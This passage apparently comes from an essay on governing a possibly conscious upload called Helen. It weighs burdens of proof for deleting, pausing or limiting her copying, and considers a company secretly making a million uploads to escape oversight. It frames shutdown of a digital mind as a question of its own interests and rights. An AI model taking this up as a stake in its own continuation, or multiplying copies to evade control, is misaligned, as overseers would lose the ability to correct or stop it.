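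The drug comparison doesn't work once an upload exists, because a drug has no interest in its own approval. If Helen is conscious, deleting her may be killing someone, and courts normally expect the accuser to prove guilt even for much lighter punishments. So whoever wants to delete her should have to prove their case. Pausing her should require less proof, and limiting how many copies she may make should require less still. To limit copying, a government wouldn't have to show that she was dangerous, since a large number of harmless uploads could still leave humans without leverage.

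A company could try to exploit this difference by making a million uploads in secret and then demanding that the government prove each one guilty. To discourage that, a law could confiscate the company's profits and forbid it to make more copies, while leaving the existing uploads running under supervision.
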